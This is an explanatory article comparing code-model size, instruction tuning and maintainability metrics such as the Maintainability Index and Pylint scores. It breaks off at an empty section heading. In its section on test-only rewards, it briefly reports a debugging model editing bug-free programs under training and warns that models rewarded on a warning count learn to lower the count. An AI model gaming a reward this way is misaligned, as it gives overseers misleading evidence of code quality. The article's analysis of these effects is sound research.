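# Do larger and instruction-tuned code models write more maintainable code, or only more correct code?

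## Models, prompts and the qualities being compared

Code-writing language models are neural networks trained on large collections of source code and text. They produce programs either by continuing a file that a programmer has begun or by answering a request in plain language. Researchers mostly grade these models by running their programs against tests. Larger models generally pass more tests than smaller ones, and further training in following instructions, called instruction tuning, usually raises the score again. But these tests check only what a program returns, not how easy it is to read, fix and extend or how much it costs to run. Researchers disagree about whether larger and instruction-tuned models also write better code in these respects.

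A small task shows the difference. Given two lists of whole numbers, return the numbers that appear in both, in ascending order and without repeats. One line is enough:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

So is this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    r = []
    for i in range(len(l1)):
        for j in range(len(l2)):
            if l1[i] == l2[j]:
                f = 0
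                for k in range(len(r)):
                    if r[k] == l1[i]:
                        f = 1
                if f == 0:
                    r.append(l1[i])
    for a in range(len(r)):
        for b in range(len(r) - 1):
            if r[b] > r[b + 1]:
                r[b], r[b + 1] = r[b + 1], r[b]
    return r
```

Both programs return the right result for every pair of lists, so a test that compares outputs cannot distinguish them, though a programmer can at a glance. Anyone who wants the looped version to keep repeats must first work out that the flag `f` removes them and that the last five lines are a hand-written sort. The looped version is also slow. On two lists of 10,000 numbers, it makes 100 million comparisons before it starts sorting, while the one-line version needs a few tens of thousands of set operations and a sort. On lists of four numbers, the size a typical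 test uses, both finish instantly.

### Size, base models and instruct models

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights adjusted in training, so a "7B" model has seven billion. Developers often release one design in several sizes, and these families are the best material for studying the effect of size. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of six models from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranging from 0.5B to 32B and all trained on the same 5.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words or code). On HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks, the share of tasks solved rises with each increase in size, from 23.8% to 36.6%, 42.7%, 53.0%, 57.9% and 60.4%.

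Parameter counts are much less useful for comparing models from different families. In the same comparison, StarCoder2-15B, from another developer, solves 37.8%, well below the Qwen model half its size. The best-known commercial models often have no published parameter count. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) leaves the sizes of GPT-4 and ChatGPT blank for this reason. Controlled evidence about size therefore comes from open families, and much of it from 2024 models that newer ones have overtaken.

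Those Qwen scores are for base models. A base model is trained to predict the next piece of text or code from what precedes it, so it continues whatever it receives. Many code models are also trained to fill a gap in the middle of a file. An instruct model is a base model after instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of requests and good responses.

Having programmers write such pairs by hand is slow and costs money, so developers usually have a stronger model write most of them. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) traces how the methods for doing this developed. In Self-Instruct, a strong model expands a few human-written examples into a large collection. In Evol-Instruct, a model repeatedly rewrites simple requests into harder ones. In OSS-Instruct, a model takes real open-source code and invents a request that the code might have answered.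 For a data set described in *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 seed pairs, and the largest Qwen2.5-Coder instruct model used them as patterns for the rest.

How pairs are selected matters as much as where they come from. For Qwen2.5-Coder, one model wrote a request to match a snippet from GitHub, a code model wrote the response, and another model scored the result against a checklist that included correctness, sensible variable names, consistent style, clarity and useful comments. The final score was a weighted sum, but Hui and colleagues do not give the weights. A later stage trained the model on preferences between candidate programs. These preferences came from tests for self-contained problems and from a language model's judgments for more complex code.

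Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, but the instruction-response pairs it uses also reflect a particular view of good code, and very often another model generated them. There is therefore reason to expect tuning to change a model's style as well as its pass rate. The direction of each change depends on the data.

### One task, two prompts

A completion-style prompt for the shared-numbers task is the start of a program:

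```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list) -> list:
    """Return the sorted, unique elements that
    appear in both lists."""
```

The model's job is to write what comes next. A chat-style prompt puts the same task as a request:

> Write a Python function called `common` that takes two lists and returns the elements found in both, sorted and without repeats.

Researchers usually give base models the completion-style prompt because these models are trained to continue text. Given the request instead, a base model may well add more requirements to it instead of answering it. Instruct models usually get the chat-style prompt, inside a template whose markers show where the request ends and the response should begin. Their responses often mix code with explanation, so researchers have to extract the code before they can run it.

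Prompting base and instruct models differently is sensible, but comparing a base model with its instruct version then changes both the tuning and the prompt. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) gave instruct models written instructions and no example, and gave base models one worked example to avoid trouble with formatting and extracting answers. The instruct version of Meta's Llama 3 70B solved 28.3% of the problems, 8.2 percentage points more than its base model, but the different prompts may account for some of that gap.

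Differences in prompt format probably distort comparisons of code quality more than comparisons of pass rates. A completion-style prompt gives the model a function name, parameter names, type hints and a docstring (the description in triple quotes), all of which a tool may later count as signs of quality. With a chat-style prompt, the model has to write most of these itself or leave them out. The prompt format alone can therefore cause differences in naming or commenting, even if tuning has no effect.

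One way around this is to hold the model fixed and change only the prompt, which is possible with BigCodeBench, another task set, because it has "Complete" and "Instruct" variants of the same tasks. In their main comparison, Chang and colleagues instead gave base and instruct models the same completion and gap-filling tasks. This keeps differences in instruction format from affecting the result, although continuing a file is what base models are trained to do. Researchers rarely give a base model a bare chat-style request, since a poor result would mostly confirm that the model had never learned to answer requests.

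### Correctness, readability, maintainability and efficiency

Much of the research on code quality takes its terms from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard. *Systems and Software Engineering* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024) reproduces the standard's 2023 text unchanged. The standard divides software product quality into nine characteristics. Correctness falls under functional suitability, while maintainability and performance efficiency are separate characteristics, and a good score on one does not imply a good score on another.

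Correctness means that a program gives accurate results. Researchers estimate it with the pass rate, the share of tasks for which the generated program passes every test. They usually report pass@1, which allows one attempt per task, while pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Jain and colleagues generated ten answers per problem and averaged the results, which makes the pass@1 estimate less variable.

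How well a pass rate measures correctness depends on the tests. The original HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per task on average. When Liu and colleagues raised the average to about 764, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models that had ranked no higher than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. The added tests exposed an error in ChatGPT's program for the shared-elements task, which the original tests had missed. The program converted its list to a set in the return statement, which lost the order.

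Test strength affects quality comparisons because the fairest ones are correct-only, meaning they score only the programs that pass. Weak tests let wrong programs into that group, and a program that omits edge cases is often shorter and simpler than one that handles them. Even with strong tests, the models being compared solve different sets of tasks. The smallest Qwen base model solves under a quarter of HumanEval+ and the largest solves three fifths, so the larger model's passing programs include answers to harder tasks, which may need longer code. Comparing the two only on tasks that both solve removes most of that imbalance.

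Maintainability is how effectively and efficiently the people responsible for a product can modify it. (The efficiency in that definition is the maintainers', not the program's.) The standard lists five parts:

| Part of maintainability | What it means for code |
|---|---|
| Modularity | A change to one component leaves the others alone |
| Reusability | The code can serve in more than one system |
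| Analysability | A maintainer can find the cause of a fault, or judge what a change would affect |
| Modifiability | A maintainer can change the code without adding defects or lowering its quality |
| Testability | Somebody can design and run a test that settles whether a requirement is met |

Maintainability is also the one characteristic in the standard that matters directly only to people doing maintenance. Ordinary users may never notice its absence. An annex distinguishes measures of the source text, measures of the running system, and observation of people at work. Most studies of generated code measure the source text by static analysis (inspection with a tool that does not run the program) and use the results as a substitute for observing people at work.

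The list does not include readability, the ease with which a person can understand code by reading it. The closest item is analysability, since a maintainer has to understand code before diagnosing it. According to the standard, analysability can in turn influence modifiability. Researchers who use the standard handle readability differently. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, puts readability and maintainability into a single category that covers naming, structure, complexity, idiomatic style and documentation. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, treat them separately in their review of 109 papers. Maintainability accounted for 17.2% of the work and readability for 12.9%, compared with 33.6% for security. Practitioners in their workshops put maintainability and readability first.

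Readability seems best treated as a large part of maintainability but not the whole, because a readable function can still be hard to change if six other files depend on its quirks. Readability is also easy to reduce to something countable. Jain and colleagues found GPT-4-Turbo's code more readable than other models', citing as support that it used 19.5 times as many comment tokens as GPT-4. That count doesn't measure whether a reader would understand the code faster.

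Efficiency is how little time and memory a correct program uses. Ordinary tests measure it poorly because their inputs are too small. Even reference solutions can be inefficient, and Liu and colleagues found three in HumanEval that ran slowly on inputs of reasonable size. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024) introduced EvalPerf, a set of 121 tasks chosen and adapted to measure efficiency with demanding inputs. Efficient code need not be maintainable. The one-line program above is both clear and fast, but programmers often make code faster in ways that make it harder to follow.

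### The task sets that recur

Much of the evidence comes from five collections of tasks. HumanEval+ has 164 hand-written Python tasks, each consisting of a function header and a docstring, and uses the enlarged tests described above. MBPP+ draws on short Python problems written by crowd workers and has 35 times as many tests as the original MBPP. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists 378 tasks in MBPP+, while Chang and colleagues used 399. BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that require several steps of reasoning and calls to a wide range of software libraries.

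ClassEval uses whole classes, which combine data with the functions that work on it, instead of single functions. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) describes its 100 tasks, in which the model receives a skeleton with the class name, constructor and method specifications, and an average of 33.1 tests check the result. Classes allow more differences in modularity than ten-line functions do. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, 511 of them by May 2024, and labels each with its release date.

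The dates guard against contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. DeepSeek's 33B base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from that September, the month of its release. Fixed task sets have no such protection, and by 2026 Kadam considered HumanEval and MBPP saturated, with nearly every model passing. Saturation helps a study of quality in one way, because comparing only correct solutions then discards few tasks. But if a model has memorised a solution, the clarity of the code reflects the skill of whoever first wrote it rather than the model's ability.

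## Three answers and what each predicts

Researchers disagree about whether size and instruction tuning improve more than the pass rate, mostly because they disagree about what leads a model to write clean code. If clean code comes from understanding the task, more capable models should write more of it. If it comes only from training that rewards clean code, more capable models may not write more of it, because most training rewards something else. Other researchers think the answer depends on which quality is measured, the training data and what the user asked for.

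### Quality rises with capability

A lot of bad code comes from not quite understanding the problem. A programmer who sees that the shared-numbers task is an intersection of two sets writes one line. One who misses this compares the lists element by element, finds repeats in the output, adds a flag to stop them, then notices that the order is wrong and adds a sort. Each patch makes another test pass but also makes the function harder to change. If models go wrong in the same way, a model that is better at working out what the task requires will need fewer patches, so the same improvement will make its code both more correct and cleaner.

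Size should also help because a larger model can retain more of the library code in its training data. It can then call an existing function where a smaller model would write twenty lines of its own.

The weakness in this argument is that base models learn from both tidy and messy code, and as they get better at prediction, they get better at imitating both. If a file is full of copied and pasted blocks, the most accurate prediction may be another copied block. Understanding the task is therefore not enough for a base model to write clean code, because the prompt and the training data also have to steer it towards clean code.

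Instruction tuning may supply that push, because people select its data. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* describes tuning as further training on high-quality code. In its experiments, correct programs from tuned models also tended to be more efficient. This surprised the researchers, because nobody had designed the tuning methods for speed, and they inferred that general tuning can improve several qualities besides correctness. They measured only one such quality, efficiency, so this inference goes well beyond their evidence. But their explanation would also apply to naming and structure, at least where developers screen the data for them, as Hui and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-Coder.

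The most recent support comes from Kadam, who tested thirteen current models in 2026 and concluded that the stronger ones write cleaner and safer code by default. They do not write faster code, which is an exception to the general view. Strength is also different from size, because the models differ in their data and training methods as well as their parameters. The finding is therefore a reason to choose a stronger model, but it doesn't show which of these differences made it better.

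### Only correctness rises

People who expect only correctness to improve base this on what training rewards. After instruction tuning, developers now often train code models further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score usually comes from a test suite. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding a model for passing every test as a standard recipe for training software engineering agents, which are models that use tools to work through a codebase over many steps.

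*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, finds that work on generating code from descriptions commonly uses functional correctness as the reward. This is practical because running a program is easy and shows what it does, while judging its structure takes a person or another model. The survey recommends keeping preference-based rewards for secondary goals and, where possible, granting them only to programs that run correctly.

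A test-only reward cannot favour clean code. Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the rewards, which makes no difference here.) If six of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.75, so every passing program scores +0.25 and every failing one −0.75. If the one-line program and the nested loops are both among the six, they get the same score. If all eight attempts pass, every score is zero. A strong model therefore gets almost no signal, about quality or anything else, from tasks it nearly always solves.

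Leaderboards have a similar effect on a larger scale, because developers keep the training recipes that score well. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers guided only by correctness may end up with models that have memorised solutions and are weak in other respects.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same argument from experience in an on-stage interview, published as Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026). He said that since December 2025 he had hardly needed to correct the code that agents gave him, but he still found it bloated, full of copy-paste and built on brittle abstractions. When he asked models to keep simplifying a small program for training language models, they couldn't. He guessed that taste doesn't improve because "it's not part of the RL" (reinforcement learning). He also thought that nothing fundamental prevented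 better taste and that the labs just hadn't done the work yet. These are one expert's impressions, but if training rewarded only passing tests, we would expect code that works but that an expert finds ugly.

Test-only rewards may lower the other qualities, not just fail to improve them. *PreciseCoder* (2026) describes a model trained with such a reward to debug programs. Early in training, the number of lines it edited rose and fell with its pass rate, and as training went on it altered bug-free programs more often. Needless edits give a maintainer more to review, and a test-only reward doesn't penalize them. Code may also become longer than necessary. Kadam cites research in which training on human preferences rewarded longer responses, and other research in which GRPO lengthened responses, especially wrong ones. Both could plausibly make code more verbose, although neither line of research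 examined code quality directly.

Some researchers reach a similar conclusion by comparing models. *On Evaluating the Efficiency of Source Code Generated by LLMs* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the efficiency of generated code is independent of both model size and the ability to write correct code. It suggests that models of different sizes in the same family perform alike because they share training data. On maintainability, *PreMaQ* (2026) concludes that neither size nor correctness identifies the model with the most maintainable code. Size could still improve maintainability on average without identifying the best of a few models.

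The best reply to this argument is that tests reward more than it assumes. Programming contests set time limits, so a very slow program fails, and a reward based on those tests favours efficiency up to the limit but no further. On a long task, an agent builds on its own earlier code, and a tangled early file makes later tests harder to pass. Rewarding correctness then also rewards some maintainability. How much depends on whether the training tasks last long enough for tangled code to cause problems. Some developers also reward more than passing tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder, some of the preferences came from a language model's judgments.

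### It depends on the quality, the data and the request

Zheng and colleagues question what counts as better code. Projects differ on whether names should be in camelCase or snake_case, and teams differ on whether a task should be written as one compact function or three reusable ones. A device with little memory may need a slower program. They call these qualities demand-dependent, meaning that no fixed standard can rank programs on them until somebody states a requirement. On this view, a good code model writes correct code to whatever specification it receives, and its most important ability is following instructions.

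This is why the RACE paper stresses preserving a model's general language and instruction-following abilities while training it on code. The best performers on its benchmark were mostly general-purpose models, and the paper notes that the developers of two strong open models had mixed a lot of ordinary text and general instructions into the training data. It is plausible that preserving these abilities helps, but the comparison makes this hard to confirm because the leading open general-purpose models were also much larger than most of the specialised ones.

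Training data shapes a model's default coding style. Zheng and colleagues found that most models default to particular styles and often fail to follow requests for different ones. For instance, Python programmers mostly use snake_case, and a model trained on their code may keep using it after a user asks for camelCase. How far a request can change the default depends on how well the model follows instructions.

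Stronger models may also improve some qualities of code and not others. Kadam found that they write cleaner code but not faster code. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) describes correctness and static analysis results as related but not interchangeable, and attributes part of the apparent trade-off between them to program length. A longer program can have more warnings in total without having more per line, so whether two models differ can depend on which of these is measured.

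"It depends" is testable only if the conditions are specified beforehand. Otherwise it can explain any result. A reasonable version is that the quality of the code a model writes by default depends on its training data, while the quality it produces on request depends on how well it follows instructions. Evidence for one half of this claim is only weak evidence for the other. Kadam points out that several benchmarks measure quality only when the prompt asks for it, which tests instruction-following rather than default quality. Most of RACE's measures work this way, so it is much better evidence about requested quality than about default quality.

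### Mixed positions and five tests

Few of these researchers hold only one view. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* finds that tuning improves efficiency but finds no clear benefit from size. Niu and colleagues also see no reliable gain from size, but they think training data and strategy matter. These positions are consistent because adding parameters helps a model fit the data it has, while tuning changes the data, so a quality can respond to one and not the other. Zheng and colleagues worry about incentives that reward only correctness, and they also claim that quality depends on demand. Karpathy criticizes current training but expects models' taste to improve if labs reward it.

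Several kinds of test can help separate the three answers. One familiar test compares models of different sizes on tasks that all of them solve, and another compares the base and instruct versions of one model with the same prompt. Explicitly asking for quality shows whether a model can write better code than it writes by default. Asking a model to extend the same code over many changes shows whether early decisions make later work harder, which is close to what maintainability means.

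Training a model to write higher-quality code tests the argument about incentives most directly, because it changes the incentive. But if the reward is a low warning count from some tool, the same argument implies that the model will learn to lower the count, whether or not the code becomes easier to change. A fair test therefore evaluates the code with a measure that was not used in training.

The predictions below are inferred from the reasoning behind each view rather than taken from any one author's list. Some overlap, so an effect's size and how far it extends to other qualities of the code can matter as much as its direction for telling the views apart.

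| Test | If quality rises with capability | If only correctness rises | If it depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models on the same solved tasks | Larger models write better code in most respects | No consistent difference in quality | Some qualities improve and others do not, and the pattern varies by model family |
| Base and instruct versions of one model | The instruct version writes better code in most respects | The pass rate rises, while other qualities move in no consistent direction | Code moves towards the style of the tuning data, for better or worse |
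| Explicit quality requests | Stronger models comply more fully, but need the request less | Mostly surface changes, such as extra comments, with little change in structure | Clear gains in the quality requested, mainly from models that follow instructions well |
| Code extended over many changes | Code from stronger models deteriorates more slowly | Code from strong and weak models deteriorates alike, unless training made messy code costly | The rate depends on whether training included long tasks and whether requests keep asking for quality |
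| Training aimed at quality | Small gains beyond those that capability already brings | Large gains on whatever the reward measures, and perhaps on nothing else | Gains in the targeted quality, with other qualities unchanged or worse |

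## What maintainability scores measure

Testing these predictions requires a way to score maintainability, and most researchers use static analysis. The Maintainability Index (MI), which runs from 0 to 100, and the Code Smell Score, which runs from 0 to 10, recur in studies of generated code, and *PreMaQ* uses both. Higher is meant to be better on each.

### The Maintainability Index

Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister introduced the index in 1992. As Van Deursen (2014) recounts in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, they started from a number of Hewlett-Packard systems written in C and Pascal, which engineers had rated for maintainability from 1 to 100. They calculated 40 measurements of each system's code and used regression to find the combination that best fitted the ratings. The version in Microsoft's Visual Studio, which many researchers now use, is:

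MI = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L) / 171

Any negative result becomes 0. L is the number of lines of code, G is cyclomatic complexity (the number of decision points plus one), and V is Halstead volume. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the documentation for a Python tool that several of these studies use, defines volume as N log₂ η. N is the total number of operators (such as `+`) and operands (the names and values they act on), and η is the number of distinct ones. A function with 25 operators and operands, 16 of them distinct, has a volume of 25 × log₂ 16 = 100.

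Suppose that function has ten lines and a complexity of 4. The volume term is 23.9, the complexity term 0.9 and the line term 37.3. Subtracting them from 171 leaves 108.8, which gives a score of 63.6. Doubling both V and L lowers the score by 8.7 points, while doubling only G lowers it by 0.5. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount with every doubling, so going from 10 lines to 20 lowers the score as much as going from 100 to 200.

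The index therefore mostly measures size. The looped program for the shared-numbers task has 16 lines and a complexity of 10, while the one-line version has 2 lines (counting the header) and a complexity of 1. The extra lines lower the looped program's score by 19.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for the extra branching. MI ranks these two programs correctly, but the gap between them would be nearly as large if the 16 lines had no branches. We would also expect a gap of about five points between two models if one wrote code 50% longer than the other's.

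Van Deursen, a software engineering researcher, objects that all the ingredients of the maintainability index rise with size, so counting lines would be simpler and easier to interpret. He also points out that the index was derived from a few small systems, and that toolmakers copied its coefficients without recalibrating them for newer languages. Radon's documentation calls the index "still a very experimental metric" and advises taking it less seriously than the tool's other measurements.

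Radon's version adds a term for comments, 50 sin(√(2.4C)), inside the brackets. C is the percentage of comment lines, converted to radians as if it were an angle in degrees, so 10% becomes about 0.175. After rescaling, the term adds 5.9 points when 1% of lines are comments, 17.6 at 10% and 23.2 at 20%. It peaks at 29.2 points when about 59% are comments. The conversion is easy to miss, but without it, 10% comment lines would subtract 28.7 points instead of adding 17.6.

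The content of comments does not affect the score. By default, Radon also counts multi-line strings as comments, including most docstrings, although according to its documentation these strings do not always document the code. A docstring copied from the prompt can therefore raise the score of the code below it.

The example function, with one comment line in ten, scores 81.3 in Radon's version and 63.6 in Visual Studio's. Scores with and without the comment term are not comparable, and *PreMaQ* leaves comments out while Zheng and colleagues include them. Another measuring tool, rust-code-analysis, includes a version with base-2 logarithms, which would give the example 47.8 on the same scale before any comment term is added. A difference between two papers' averages may therefore come entirely from the formulas they used, not from the models.

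Visual Studio labels any score of 20 or more as good. If the example function grew in proportion, it would need more than 160 lines to score below 20. Almost any answer to a HumanEval task would be labeled good, so researchers compare average scores instead, and the comparison depends entirely on small differences between short programs.

### The Code Smell Score

The Code Smell Score comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code against a long list of rules. Pylint sorts its messages into errors (definite mistakes that may crash the program), warnings (questionable usage), refactoring messages (signs of needlessly complex structure) and conventions (breaches of style). *PreMaQ* gives the formula as:

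Score = 10 − 10 × (5E + W + R + C) / S

Here E, W, R and C are the numbers of messages of each type, and S is the number of statements. Negative results again become 0, and any program that Pylint cannot process also scores 0. In a ten-statement function, one error lowers the score by five points and one convention message lowers it by one.

Many of the issues the score counts concern naming, layout and missing documentation. Convention messages were the largest group for most of the 73 models in *Beyond Functional Correctness*. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) excluded Pylint's rules on style, formatting, naming and documentation because such judgments are subjective or depend on context. They kept 350 rules about how code functions and is structured. Two studies that both report "Pylint issues" can therefore be counting largely different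 things.

Because the score divides by the number of statements, each message lowers a short program's score more. By default, Pylint reports a missing docstring for the file and for each function. The one-line program has no docstrings and only two statements, the function definition and the return, so its two messages give it a score of 0. The looped program gets the same two messages, but it has 16 statements and scores 8.75. Even if Pylint reported three more problems with its loops, the looped program would still score 6.9. Adding two docstrings to the one-line program would raise its score from 0 to 10 without changing how it works.

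The two scores rank this pair of programs in opposite orders, and something similar happens with real code. *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark in which models maintain existing codebases, compared models' code with human solutions to the problems the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models scored higher than the human code on Pylint, but all 20 scored lower on MI. *SWE-CI* interprets this as code that is tidy on the surface but complex underneath. The MI formula gives little support to this interpretation, because ten extra decision points lower the score by only 1.3 points. Longer code would lower it much more, and so would fewer comments if the version used counts them.

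### How comparisons between models go wrong

Incomplete code tends to be short, and short code gets a high MI. Suppose a task asks for the average of a list, or zero if the list is empty. This program crashes on an empty list:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

This one is right:

```python
def mean(xs):
    if not xs:
        return 0.0
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The two lines that fix the bug lower the score by 6.7 points, not counting the effect of the increase in volume. A weak model that omits edge cases would therefore appear to write more maintainable code than a model that handles them.

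Improta and colleagues met this problem when they took 787,562 Python, Java and C functions from open-source projects and had three language models write each one from its description. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones and scored 7 to 10 points higher on MI in every language. Improta and colleagues did not treat the higher scores as evidence of better maintainability, because shorter functions with fewer branches get a higher MI automatically. They thought the human functions were longer largely because they handled errors, edge cases and configuration that the models had left out.

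*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) concluded from average MI scores that a tuned CodeLlama-7B's code appeared more maintainable than human code. The model averaged 67.21 and the human code 57.74. The model's programs were also shorter, averaging 10.57 lines against 13.30. Going by the study's averages, length accounts for only about two of the nine points and branching for a tenth of a point. The study used Radon, which counts comments in MI, so a difference in commenting may explain much of the rest.

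Comparing only passing programs removes most of the broken ones and can change the result considerably. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, OpenAI's o3 had an average MI of 71.18 for all its programs on hard contest tasks and 60.50 for those that passed. But stronger models' passing programs still include answers to harder tasks, which can have a large effect on MI.

Suppose a benchmark has ten easy tasks, each solved in ten lines like the example function, and ten hard tasks, each solved in 40 lines with a volume of 400 and a complexity of 10. The short programs score 63.6 and the long ones 45.5. A weak model that solves only the easy tasks averages 63.6. A strong model that writes the same code for the easy tasks and also solves the hard ones averages 54.6, nine points lower, only because its average includes the hard tasks.

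The same mixing of easy and hard tasks can hide the effect of broken code. In *PreMaQ*, for all four models, the passing programs had a higher average MI than the full set of programs, probably because failures were concentrated on tasks that need long answers. Zheng and colleagues try to limit such problems by comparing models only on a fixed set of 100 class-writing tasks. Every model then faces the same difficulty, but a terse program can still outscore a more thorough one.

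Issue counts can be reported as totals or rates, and the two can rank programs differently. A 10-line program with 4 Pylint messages has fewer messages than a 40-line program with 10, but more per 100 lines (40 against 25). Such reversals are common in practice because some messages, such as the one about a missing file docstring, appear at most once per file regardless of length. *Beyond Functional Correctness* found that passing programs from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had 5.19 messages per program on easy tasks and 13.87 on hard ones, while messages per 100 lines fell from 45.68 to 33.78.

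Total issues and issues per line can both mislead. The total matters because a maintainer has to deal with every issue, but it makes a model look worse for attempting tasks that need more code. Dividing by lines of code avoids that problem but makes padded programs look better, since extra lines without issues lower the rate. Reporting both, along with program length, at least lets readers see which of these is happening.

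### Agreement with developers' judgments

The best evidence for MI comes from developers' ratings of whole files. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) compared several scores with ratings of 304 files from five open-source Java projects. The ratings came from an earlier project in which at least three of 70 professional developers assessed each file. For 78% of the files, the majority view was that the file was maintainable.

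At Visual Studio's threshold of 20, MI identified the maintainable files with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the average individual expert. F1 combines the share of a method's picks that are correct with the share of maintainable files it finds. A rule that called every file maintainable would also score about 0.88, so MI's result is less impressive than it sounds.

A more informative measure is AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen maintainable file above a randomly chosen unmaintainable one, where guessing gives 0.5. The table also shows how well each method identified the unmaintainable files, which is what a team would normally use such a method to do. Code Health, a commercial score from CodeScene, combines 25 kinds of code smell in Java. SonarQube's debt ratio is the estimated time needed to fix a file's issues divided by the estimated time needed to write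 the file.

| Method | AUC | Share of unmaintainable files it flagged | Share of flagged files that were unmaintainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Health | 0.95 | 77% | 89% |
| Line count (flag above 275) | 0.95 | 71% | 87% |
| Maintainability Index | 0.89 | 55% | 64% |
| Average expert | 0.83 | – | – |
| SonarQube debt ratio | 0.60 | 12% | 11% |

MI agrees with the consensus better than a typical developer does, so it has some value. But a plain line count does better still, which supports Van Deursen's objection that the formula starts with size and then makes the prediction worse. SonarQube's ratio did badly mainly because it flagged tiny files. One five-line Java class had three minor issues and an estimated 35 minutes of repairs, so it got a D on a scale from A to E, though the experts considered it maintainable. The Code Smell Score had the same problem with the one-line program, which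 was in a different language.

Code Health's result deserves some caution because Tornhill founded CodeScene and Borg leads its research. But line count, in which they have no similar stake, matched Code Health on AUC.

Agreement on these files may not carry over to generated functions. Dillmann, Siebert and Trendowicz (2024) used the same files in *Evaluation of large language models for assessing code maintainability* and report that they range from 4 to 1,627 lines, with a median of 56.5, excluding comments and blank lines. Unsurprisingly, developers find a 1,000-line file harder to maintain than a 20-line one, and any measure of size will reflect that. But two models' answers to the same short task might be 12 and 15 lines long, and ratings of whole files are little help in judging which is easier to change.

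Dillmann and colleagues also show that file length can reverse an apparent relationship with maintainability. They measured how hard each file was for ten language models to predict, expecting developers to rate less predictable code as less maintainable. This held among files of similar length. Without that control, less predictable files were rated more maintainable, because short files were both harder to predict and easier to maintain. Line count was still a better guide to the ratings than predictability, and combining the two was not significantly better than using line count alone.

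The most encouraging evidence on short snippets is for another measure, Cognitive Complexity, which counts branching but gives extra weight to nesting. Kadam cites an analysis that pooled about 24,000 ratings of 427 snippets. People took longer to understand code with higher Cognitive Complexity and rated it harder to follow. The score was less clearly related to whether they understood the code correctly.

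Tools designed to predict readability have done worse. *Revisiting code readability improvement with LLMs* (Vitale, Guglielmi et al., 2026) reviews research that found only a weak correlation between existing readability models and developers' ratings. Models tailored to individual developers' earlier ratings were not effective either, so differences in taste are probably not the whole explanation. Vitale and colleagues studied how well language models improve readability. They judged that automatic comparisons provided very little information, so they inspected about 9,500 suggested changes by hand.

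Language models are not yet reliable judges of maintainability. On one benchmark that Kadam cites, models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In another study, language models used as judges changed their scores after superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments.

### Time, defects and later changes

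Ratings are still opinions, and there is less evidence about the work of changing code, which is how the standard defines maintainability. Borg and colleagues report earlier research on commercial software in which files with the worst Code Health had 15 times as many defects as healthy files and took 124% more time to change. *QUPER-MAn* (2025), a later paper from the same team, says that Code Health was associated with implementation time and defect density in a larger data set of 39 commercial projects. Density adjusts for file size, which matters because large files would have more defects anyway. These results are the best reason to think that static analysis can measure something maintainers care about. However, they concern Code Health on large systems, and studies of generated code more often use MI or Pylint.

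The evidence is weaker for simple counts of rule violations. Borg and colleagues cite research that found no correlation between the number of SonarQube violations in a file and the time developers took to fix issues. In *Code readability assessment and improvement*, Dantas and Maia (2026) note that developers leave many tool warnings unaddressed in real projects, and that the tools miss some readability improvements developers make.

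The closest test for generated code is to change a requirement and see whether a model can update the program without breaking it. Kadam describes one such study, MaintainCoder, in which several systems that combined multiple models produced code with a high MI, but the code became less correct when the requirements changed. MI and cyclomatic complexity also gave conflicting results in the study, so a researcher could have reached opposite conclusions about the code's maintainability depending on which one they reported.

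## Model size and the maintainability of code that passes its tests

Two studies from October 2026 are the broadest comparisons so far of maintainability scores among models that write correct code. In one, the largest of four models passes far more tests than the others, but its passing code has the lowest Maintainability Index. In the other, which covers 73 models, those that solve more contest problems tend to write longer code with more branches. The models differ in much besides size, so neither result shows that extra parameters make code harder to maintain. Researchers who compared sizes within one model family found that size alone changed the code rather little.

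### Four models from 6.7B to 27B

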